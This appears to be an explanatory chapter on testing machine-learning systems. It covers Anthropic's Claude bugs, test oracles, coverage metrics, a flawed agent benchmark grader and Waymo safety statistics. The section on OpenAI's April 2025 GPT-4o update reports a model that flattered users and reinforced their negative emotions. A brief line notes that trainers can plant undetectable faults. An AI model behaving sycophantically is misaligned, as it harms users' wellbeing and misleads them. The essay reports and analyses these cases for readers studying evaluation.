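The earliest bug was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of the requests for a model called Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The system also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people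 using Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

On 25 August, Anthropic engineers introduced a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting sometimes caused the model to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so it could put Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question, or make obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

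The history of the remaining bug began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable next token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, so the most probable token could differ between steps. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch itself and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it.

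It had been hiding a different bug, in the compiler for the TPU chips. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The failures could depend on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there too as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method.

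Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers, and trial releases to small groups. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems occurred. Afterwards, the company said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. This supports Schmelzer's advice to test in production, although the bugs were in code and settings that testers following his argument would have trusted.

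A second round of complaints, this time about Claude Code, followed in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes them to three changes to the product; the model's weights had not changed.

One of the changes was a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen. The company's tests had shown that this made results slightly worse but waits much shorter. Users disliked the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

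Another was a plain programming error. When a user came back after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save computing costs. Instead it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, automated tests of separate parts and of the whole program, and trial use by staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the problem harder to reproduce, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause.

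The third change was to the system prompt, the written instructions that a product sends to the model along with a user's request. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to use at most 25 words between actions and, in most cases, at most 100 in the final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

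Another reason the problems went unnoticed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, is that many employees were using different versions of the program from the one customers had. The article also mentions an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had become more likely to change code without studying it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms match.

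### Why the search is only approximate

The routing error and the deleted reasoning were ordinary programming bugs. Once the engineers found the responsible code, they could read it, see what was wrong and correct it. The hard part was recognising that there was a bug at all, because a model's answers vary and some are wrong even without a bug.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model has a 90% chance of answering each one correctly. It will get about 900 right, but chance alone typically moves the total up or down by 9 or 10 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 is 9.5). A routing error that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about 8 questions. Even if it made all 8 answers wrong, it would lower the total by only about 7 on average, which is less than the ordinary variation.

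Opacity does not cause this difficulty, since a program with readable rules and random outputs would have it too. Engineers can reduce it by testing with more questions or by checking the code around the model separately. TrainCheck and OpGuard avoid it by checking the arithmetic instead of the model's answers, because engineers know what the arithmetic should do.

Opacity matters when a network has learned the wrong rule even though its arithmetic is correct. If the training images include too few pedestrians at night, two training runs can match bit for bit and produce the same dangerous network. Comparing the runs won't reveal the fault, and engineers have no written version of the correct rule to check them against.

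Opacity also makes it hard to trace a particular failure to a particular error in the data. If an ordinary billing program takes a wrong tax rate from a table, developers can check the log to see which row it used. Training leaves no such record, because many other examples change the same weights that a wrong label changes. To prove by Zeller's standard that the label caused a failure, developers would have to retrain the model without it. For a model like BLOOM-176B, that would take nearly a million GPU hours. Even if the failure then disappeared, the label might not have been the cause, since retraining changes all the weights.

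Developers therefore usually look for groups of suspect examples, such as pages with litigation codes, and measure how the score changes without them. An earlier team had already used methods for explaining a model's outputs and noticed that the codes seemed to influence document classifiers, but Larson and Leach had to remove the codes to find out how much they mattered. Their 11 points are an average over many pages, and do not show which individual pages a model would have misread without the code.

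Even a plain English instruction can be a bug that nobody recognises by reading it. For example, an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words is easy to understand, but nobody could tell from the wording that it would make the model worse at programming.

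## How can a tester tell that an output is wrong?

To tell whether an output is right, a tester needs something to compare it with, called a test oracle. For next_date, the function that returns the following day, the oracle is the calendar. Many programs have no oracle this good, and the difficulty of getting one is known as the oracle problem. The problem is older than the current use of machine learning. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012.

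Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Suppose a tester of next_date has no calendar and checks only that the day number rises by one or returns to 1. This check is complete, because every correct answer passes, but it isn't sound, because the impossible date 29 February 1900 passes too. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls an error that the oracle accepts a "miss", and a correct output that it rejects a "false alarm".

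The problem is worse in machine learning because developers often use it for tasks whose rules nobody can write down. If someone had a rule for finding pedestrians in an array of pixels, programmers could have coded it. People can recognise pedestrians, so developers collect labelled images instead. These images then serve as the specification, which defines the right answer only for the images it contains.

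The oracle problem would exist even without opacity, because testing a readable program for recognising pedestrians would also require labelled images. But a tester who lacked the right answer could still read that program and notice a mistake in its logic, such as the condition "upright and not dark". With a neural network, the tester usually has only the output to judge.

### Equal scores, different rules

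Testers usually check a model's outputs against held-out data, the labelled examples that developers keep out of training. Some of the labels may be wrong, and the examples cover only the situations that someone collected. Held-out data also cannot distinguish two models that have learned different rules but give the same answers on the sample. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many such models.

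A model with two weights can illustrate this. Let x1 be 1 if a street image shows a person and 0 if it doesn't, and let x2 do the same for a pedestrian crossing. The car brakes if the score is above 0.5:

score = w1·x1 + w2·x2

Suppose that in the labelled images people appear only at crossings, and every crossing has someone on it. Then the inputs x1 and x2 are always equal, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the labels perfectly. Because the inputs are equal, training changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays the same. If the random starting weights are 0.3 and −0.3, training ends at 0.8 and 0.2, and swapping the starting weights swaps the final ones.

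Both models get every held-out image right. But when someone crosses the road where there is no crossing, x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and the model with w1 = 0.8 brakes while the model with w1 = 0.2 does not. The code has no bug and the labels are correct, and chance determined which model the developers got.

The same thing happens in large networks. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers trained on the same data with the same code but different random seeds. All fifty had nearly the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test. The researchers then tested them on versions of the test images with common flaws such as motion blur, pixelation or altered brightness. On some of these, accuracy varied between the models by orders of magnitude more than on the clean images. A model that did well on one kind of flaw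 did not necessarily do well on another.

The team found similar variation in two research projects on medical images. Models for detecting eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Models for recognising skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy on individual skin types varied with the seed. The team had validated these early research models only on randomly held-out data, and regulators expect further checks before a company sells a medical device.

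D'Amour and Heller recommend stress tests, which measure each further requirement directly. For the street model, that would mean testing it on images of people away from crossings. But someone has to think of the requirement first. An engineer who can read the weights 0.2 and 0.8, and knows what x1 and x2 stand for, can see that the model relies on crossings before anyone takes such a picture. In a large network, engineers generally can't read this from the weights, so they depend on thinking of the right test.

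### Comparing models with each other

Testers don't need labels if they have two models for the same task. They can give both models the same input and investigate when the answers differ, a method called differential testing. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of self-driving cars from several makers. If one car decides to turn left and the others turn right, one of them is probably wrong.

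DeepXplore searches for such disagreements automatically. It starts from an input on which the models agree, such as a picture that two networks both classify as a car. It then works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the outputs. This is the same kind of slope calculation as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. DeepXplore alters the image to raise one network's score for "car" and lower the other's, and repeats this until they disagree. Testers can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting.

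Pei and colleagues tried this on 15 models and found thousands of errors. The program took about a second on a laptop, on average, to find each error. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a bend. When the image was slightly darker, it steered right, which would have sent the car into the guardrail.

Differential testing misses any mistake that the models share. If two models each misread 1% of images independently, they will both be wrong on about 0.01%. If they have learned the same mistakes from the same data, they may both be wrong on as many as 1%, and comparing them will not reveal any of these errors if their wrong answers match. Document classifiers, for instance, may agree only because they have all learned to use tobacco litigation codes. When the models disagree, someone still has to decide which is right.

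### A mirrored road

Metamorphic testing needs only one model. The tester may not know the right answer for either of two inputs, but does know how the two answers should be related. If a camera image shows an empty road bending left, its mirror image shows the same road bending right. The steering angle should therefore be the same size with the opposite sign:

angle(mirrored image) = −angle(original image)

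Suppose negative angles mean left, and the model gives −4.0° for the original image and +1.5° for the mirrored one. If the first answer was right, the second should have been +4.0°, so at least one is wrong, but the tester cannot tell which from this test. The mirrored answer is wrong if the correct angle for the original image is −4.0°, the original answer is wrong if it is −1.5°, and both are wrong if it is −3.0°.

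The tester can calculate the minimum size of the error. If the correct angle for the original image is θ, the correct angle for the mirrored image is −θ. The two errors are then (−4.0 − θ) and (1.5 + θ), which add up to −2.5° whatever θ is, so at least one answer must be off by 1.25° or more. The size of the error matters because steering has no single right answer, and a driver who turned the wheel half a degree further might have driven just as well. If the specification allows an error of 1°, the model has failed. If it allows 1.5°, the test is inconclusive because both errors could be within the limit.

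The test misses errors that cancel out. A model that answers −4.0° for a picture and +4.0° for its mirror image passes even if the road bends the other way, and so does a model that always answers 0°. The expected relation between the two angles can also be wrong. In a mirrored picture of a busy street, the traffic is on the wrong side of the road and the signs are backwards, so the correct steering angle may no longer be the opposite of the original. A person has to decide which pictures the relation holds for.

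Researchers have built tools on other relations of this kind. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) mentions two such tools. DeepTest applies geometric changes to road images, and DeepRoad uses a neural network to redraw a road scene in rain or snow.

### Does it help to count neurons?

With methods like these, testers can produce as many test inputs as they like, but they need a way to judge whether a set of inputs is varied enough. For ordinary programs, they often measure code coverage. Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because every input runs through the same multiplications. Pei and colleagues found that for most of their systems, a single random input executed 100% of the code.

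They proposed counting units instead, which they call neurons:

neuron coverage = units that at least one test raises above a threshold ÷ all units

Each input that executed all the code on its own activated less than 10% of the neurons. The idea was that inputs that activate more neurons test more of the rules the network has learned.

The braking network with six weights is a counterexample. An image with x1 = 0.9 (a clear upright shape) and x2 = 0.5 (a fairly dark background) gives h1 = 0.68, h2 = 0.05 and a score of 0.65, so the car correctly brakes. Both units are above zero, so this one test gives 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, but the car will still fail to brake for the same person against a darker background.

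Full coverage can also be easy to reach in larger networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and reports that more faults turned up after coverage was complete.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage goes with better tests. They generated 2,095 sets of test images, with more than 200,000 images in total, for eight networks that read digits, classified photographs or steered a car. They made the images with adversarial attacks, which calculate small changes to an input that cause a wrong output, and added a term to the calculation to increase coverage. Of their 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a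 negative correlation between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 results.

The study has limits, some of which the researchers point out. They found a lack of correlation, which does not prove that raising coverage makes tests worse, and they do not call the measure useless. They also counted successful attacks as defects, and these may differ from the failures a car has on the road. *DeepXplore* found real errors while raising neuron coverage, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that such successes probably come from searching for errors directly rather than from the coverage.

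Newer measures also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one called Neural Coverage, which is based on how widely the units' values spread. If two tests give a unit the values +10 and −10, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 100. Adding two tests with the values +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the tester has run more tests. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the figure, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Coverage is 62.5 if the ±5 tests run first and 100 if they run last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

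Code coverage doesn't reliably predict how many bugs a set of tests will find either. But when a line of code has not run, a programmer can read it, see what it is for and write a test that reaches it. A unit that no test has activated has no stated purpose, so the tester doesn't know what the tests are missing.

### When the oracle is wrong

Some outputs, such as a summary or a reply to a customer, can be right in many wordings. People can judge them, but this is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model instead.

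Language models also help to test ordinary software. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviewed 83 studies of this practice. In 65, the model wrote a check that something else ran, and in 16 the model itself judged the output. Mughal and Bilal also recorded what could justify each verdict. In 35 studies, it was mainly a written description of what the software should do. In 17, it was mainly the existing code or its tests, so a bug already in the code counts as correct. In another 17, it was only what the model had learned in training. Overall, 42 of the 83 studies used no specification to reach a verdict.

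Suppose a programmer writes a leap-year function that treats every fourth year as a leap year. A model that checks the function without a specification and makes the same mistake will approve the bug. Researchers can measure how often this happens by planting faults and counting how many the model's oracle catches, but only 13 of the 83 studies in the review did so to check the oracle. Most compared the model's oracle with an existing one. In 38 studies, researchers reported checks too weak to catch the faults they should, and in 11 they mentioned checks that were too strict. The review excluded studies in which the system being tested was a language model, so its figures do not show how well models judge other models.

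An error in the test material can mislead a tester as much as a bad judge can. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes such an error in Ballı's own work. Ballı tested how well three language models, acting as judges, could choose between a correct answer and a wrong one. The English answers came from an existing benchmark, and two of the three models wrote the Turkish ones. One model chose correctly 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish.

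The gap came from a mistake in the experiment's settings. Ballı had limited the judges' output to five tokens because they needed to produce only "A" or "B", and the limit accidentally also applied to a model writing the Turkish answers. Many of its wrong answers broke off after a few words. The gap had appeared with 50 questions and remained with 500, and an experiment with a different model writing the answers seemed to confirm Ballı's detailed explanation for it. Ballı discovered the mistake only by reading the answers, and the gap disappeared when the limit was raised to 300 tokens.

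A simple metamorphic check can catch some faults of this kind. Ballı took 50 sentences containing numbers and made "wrong" versions by changing a number, but deliberately left 20 unchanged. A program that compared each version with its original found all 20. This comparison is not possible when a model writes the wrong answers freely, and Ballı advises researchers to read 15 to 20 of them from each source before calculating anything.

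Ordinary code can also make an oracle unreliable. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) audited the scoring of τ-bench, a benchmark for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. In its retail tests, a language model plays a customer and the agent changes orders in a database. The scoring function compares the agent's final database with the one produced by a reference solution, and checks that the agent's replies contain required text.

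To work out the expected result, the function resets the database and runs the reference solution in it, but doesn't restore the agent's version. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because the function records the agent's version before the reset. But Chen's software called the function again after each session, when the database already held the reference solution. The function then compared the reference solution with itself, so an agent that said goodbye and did nothing else could pass the database check.

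Chen had run 4,320 sessions with four agents. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5% after Chen replayed each agent's recorded actions in a clean database. Some agents lost more than others. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place with 98.0% to third with 64.4%, and Qwen3.7-Plus moved into first with 73.1%. Chance could explain both the old and the new leader's margin over second place, but not the gap between the new top two and DeepSeek's model in the corrected scores.

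Chen then built eight checks for scoring functions, including whether scoring changes the database and whether an agent that does nothing fails. To test the checks, Chen planted 21 faults in each of three scoring set-ups. The fault measurably changed how the scoring behaved in 57 of the 63 combinations, and the checks caught 54 of these. Chen designed the faults, so this result does not measure how often the checks would catch unknown ones. The checks also missed a flaw in the original function, which accepts a required number even when it appears only as part of a longer one.

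### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o that had passed the company's tests, but had to withdraw it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

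OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This kind of training scores the model's answers and makes the model more likely to write the sort that score well. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

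Before the release, the company ran its usual checks. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

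OpenAI also had experienced staff hold long conversations with the model, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

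The managers therefore had to weigh good figures against a few people's unease, and they went with the figures. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

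OpenAI had a written specification that covered this fault, but it had no test that checked the model's answers against the specification. The A/B tests were a poor substitute because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used as a reward signal in training. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for the user.

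The missing test mattered more because the model was opaque. Engineers could read the list of changes and each reward, but they could not tell from the new weights that the combination would make the model sycophantic. They could only have found out from its answers. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B tests look good.

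## How sure can testing or proof make a manufacturer?

Even with a perfect test oracle, testers learn only about the inputs they try. If they can read the program's logic, they can extend the result to other inputs. For example, someone who has read the repaired next_date can test 1,462 dates and conclude that all the others work too. Testers can rarely make such an argument from a model's weights, so its manufacturer has to rely mostly on sampling, which means trying many inputs and estimating from the results how often the product will fail.

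### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails on any one trial with probability p. It gets through a single trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run without failures is very unlikely. Testers commonly rule out any p that would make their clean run less than 5% likely, so the largest p they cannot rule out satisfies

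(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million trials, a tester therefore needs 3 million trials without a failure. The 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 if there is one failure and to 6.3 if there are two. The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the trials alone can't show that.

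The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), published by RAND, an American research organisation. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial and calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra adds in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks, but a company would have to put them on the road before it had the evidence.

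Real cars do have failures, and a manufacturer may want to show that its cars are better than human drivers and not merely as good. Both make the distances longer:

| What the test drive should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures allowed) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
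| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (if it truly is, the test has an 80% chance of showing it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the death rate takes the most driving because deaths are the rarest outcome. To estimate a rate to within 20%, a tester has to observe about 96 events, which takes longer when the cars are safer. Kalra and Paddock also warn that the human rate used for comparison changes over time, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

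### Waymo's 271 million miles

In 2016 these distances were far beyond what any company could drive. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the shortest distance RAND gave for deaths.

Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that federal rules require it to file. The human figures come from police records in the same counties, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes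 are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and lists each city as a 100% reduction. In Los Angeles the cars drove 67.1 million miles, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 3/67.1, or 0.045 per million miles. That is still about 70% below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta they drove only 8.6 million miles, so the true rate could be as high as 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record therefore does not yet show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

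An independent study supports the injury figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined crash reports from several companies for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and kept only 22% of the 736. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than for human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

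IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common measure for comparing companies' safety claims.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. That is one per 64 million miles, compared with about one death per 80 million miles for American drivers overall. But with only two crashes, the 95% confidence range runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so Waymo's cars could be several times safer than the average or several times more dangerous. RAND's figure of 275 million miles no longer applies, because it assumes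 no deaths. With two, the required distance rises to about 580 million miles. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, agrees that the company has not driven enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

Critics also question whether the comparison is fair. Koopman points out that a robotaxi is empty for about half its miles and otherwise often carries one person, while an ordinary taxi always has a driver and usually carries a passenger for half the distance. On those assumptions, a robotaxi carries on average a third as many people who could be injured. Hubbard confirms in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no passenger. Empty seats cannot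 explain the whole difference in injury crashes, though, because Waymo (2026) also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

Waymo's cars can call on remote staff, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that nobody can judge the cars' safety without knowing how much these people help. Waymo replies that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. Either way, Waymo's driving record covers the whole service, including the sensors, the ordinary code and the remote staff, so it does not give a failure rate for any one model inside the car.

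### When the record stops applying

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. Consecutive camera frames are not, because each is nearly identical to the one before. At 30 frames per second, 3 million frames cover less than 28 hours of driving. If the scene changes only every ten seconds, those frames amount to 10,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 10,000 instead of one in a million.

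The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both results are calculated correctly, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would get an accuracy of 90.7%.

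Distribution shift has the same effect on a product that is already in use. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so the miles driven there are not evidence of how its cars handle snow. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that the miles were mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and so do not represent how people typically drive.

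Finally, the product must not change during the trials, but companies update their software often. Koopman says they should "reset the odometer" after a major update, which would leave them with much less evidence of safety. A new version that had driven 20 million miles without a death would have an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the human rate in RAND's study.

Victor replies that every major update goes through rigorous tests on roads and in simulation. Miles driven before an update are also of some use. After 71.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in 71% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than the human benchmark, and the figure is now 82%. The updates in between do not seem to have made the cars more dangerous on average. This is evidence that the company's way of developing software works, but a single update could still make the cars more dangerous.

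Engineers have less need to restart testing when they can read what has changed. If a programmer corrects the leap-year line in next_date, a colleague can see that the line that adds one to the year on 31 December is unchanged, so the old tests of that line still count. Retraining a model changes all its weights together, so nobody can tell which old test results still hold.

Random tests also offer limited protection against sabotage. Theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some faults that no efficient test can detect.

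### A statistical model of the road

Wiesbrock proposes designing test cases to be representative. Engineers start with the operational design domain, the conditions in which a product is meant to operate. They list what can occur there, such as kinds of weather, track and signal, and divide each into classes, such as strong or weak wind. They then assign each class a probability and describe how the classes depend on each other. Skiers, for example, are unlikely in hot regions. An algorithm uses this information to calculate the probability of every combination of classes. In the pet example, 3/7 of the animals are dogs and perhaps a third of dogs are black, so one test image in seven should show a black dog.

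Testers can then draw test cases at random according to these probabilities, or reweight results they already have. They can also calculate in advance when to stop. Wiesbrock mentions a requirement that a train's detector miss a person on the tracks in at most one case in a million. Suppose a detector misses a person in only one case in two million. If the tester wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting this detector, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that only just meets the limit, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 32 million test cases. This is about ten times as many as the 3/n rule requires, but the detector can fail some of them and still pass. Since someone has to label each case, Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulation.

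An average can also hide a high miss rate in one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, the detector must miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement, although the detector misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the requirement allows. The manufacturer has to prove the rate for each group with a separate, full set of trials.

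All this depends on choosing the right classes. Wiesbrock says that engineers should keep subdividing them until the product is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class, but admits that this can hardly be done systematically. Opacity is a large part of the reason. A tester can find such classes in next_date by reading the code, but nobody can tell from a network's weights that its answers depend on, say, a pedestrian crossing. If the engineers do not list that feature, their probabilities will not account for it. Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of real conditions is better than none, and in experiments by the same group, even rough statistical models did significantly better than test cases chosen by combination alone. These are good reasons to use the method, but the confidence level it gives is only as reliable as the engineers' list of features.

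### Aircraft software had the problem first

Even before machine learning, testing could not establish very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered the kind of requirement that applies to flight controls, that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a single copy being tested would run for over 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies tested together would take 114 years, and fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

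Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a possible shortcut called a "reliability growth model," which measures how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extends the trend. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before, so it takes longer to find. At ten inputs per second, the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

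Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. The combined failure rate would be very low if the versions failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. A manufacturer that puts two neural networks in a car to check each other has the same difficulty.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Suppose the only evidence about a system is that it has run for t hours without a failure, and that every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is then t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. To justify more confidence than that, a manufacturer needs evidence besides the test record.

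For conventional software, some of that evidence can come from the code. Engineers can read it to rule out whole classes of failure, although this does not produce a figure such as one in a billion. The makers of an opaque model face the same limits on testing but have much less of this other evidence.

### What a proof covers

Opacity does not make proofs about a network impossible. The network is arithmetic, and a proof can follow the arithmetic for a whole range of inputs at once. The braking network with six weights is small enough to do by hand. The car brakes if the score, h1 − 0.6·h2, is above 0.3. Suppose the manufacturer wants to prove that it always brakes for a clear upright shape (x1 from 0.8 to 1) against a fairly light background (x2 from 0.2 to 0.4). The lowest possible score combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2:

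- h1 = max(0, 1.2·x1 − 0.8·x2) is smallest when x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.4, which gives 0.96 − 0.32 = 0.64.
- h2 = max(0, −0.5·x1 + x2) is largest at the same values, where it is max(0, −0.4 + 0.4) = 0.
- The score is therefore at least 0.64 − 0.6 × 0 = 0.64.

The car brakes for every combination in the range, including those nobody has tested. Sampling cannot show that it brakes for the untested ones.

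Bounding each unit separately can give too loose a bound. Take a network whose input x, between −1 and 1, is a car's position relative to the centre of its lane. One unit computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately proves only that the output is at most 2. The output actually never exceeds 1, because the units are never both above zero. To prove this, the verifier has to treat positive and negative x as separate cases.

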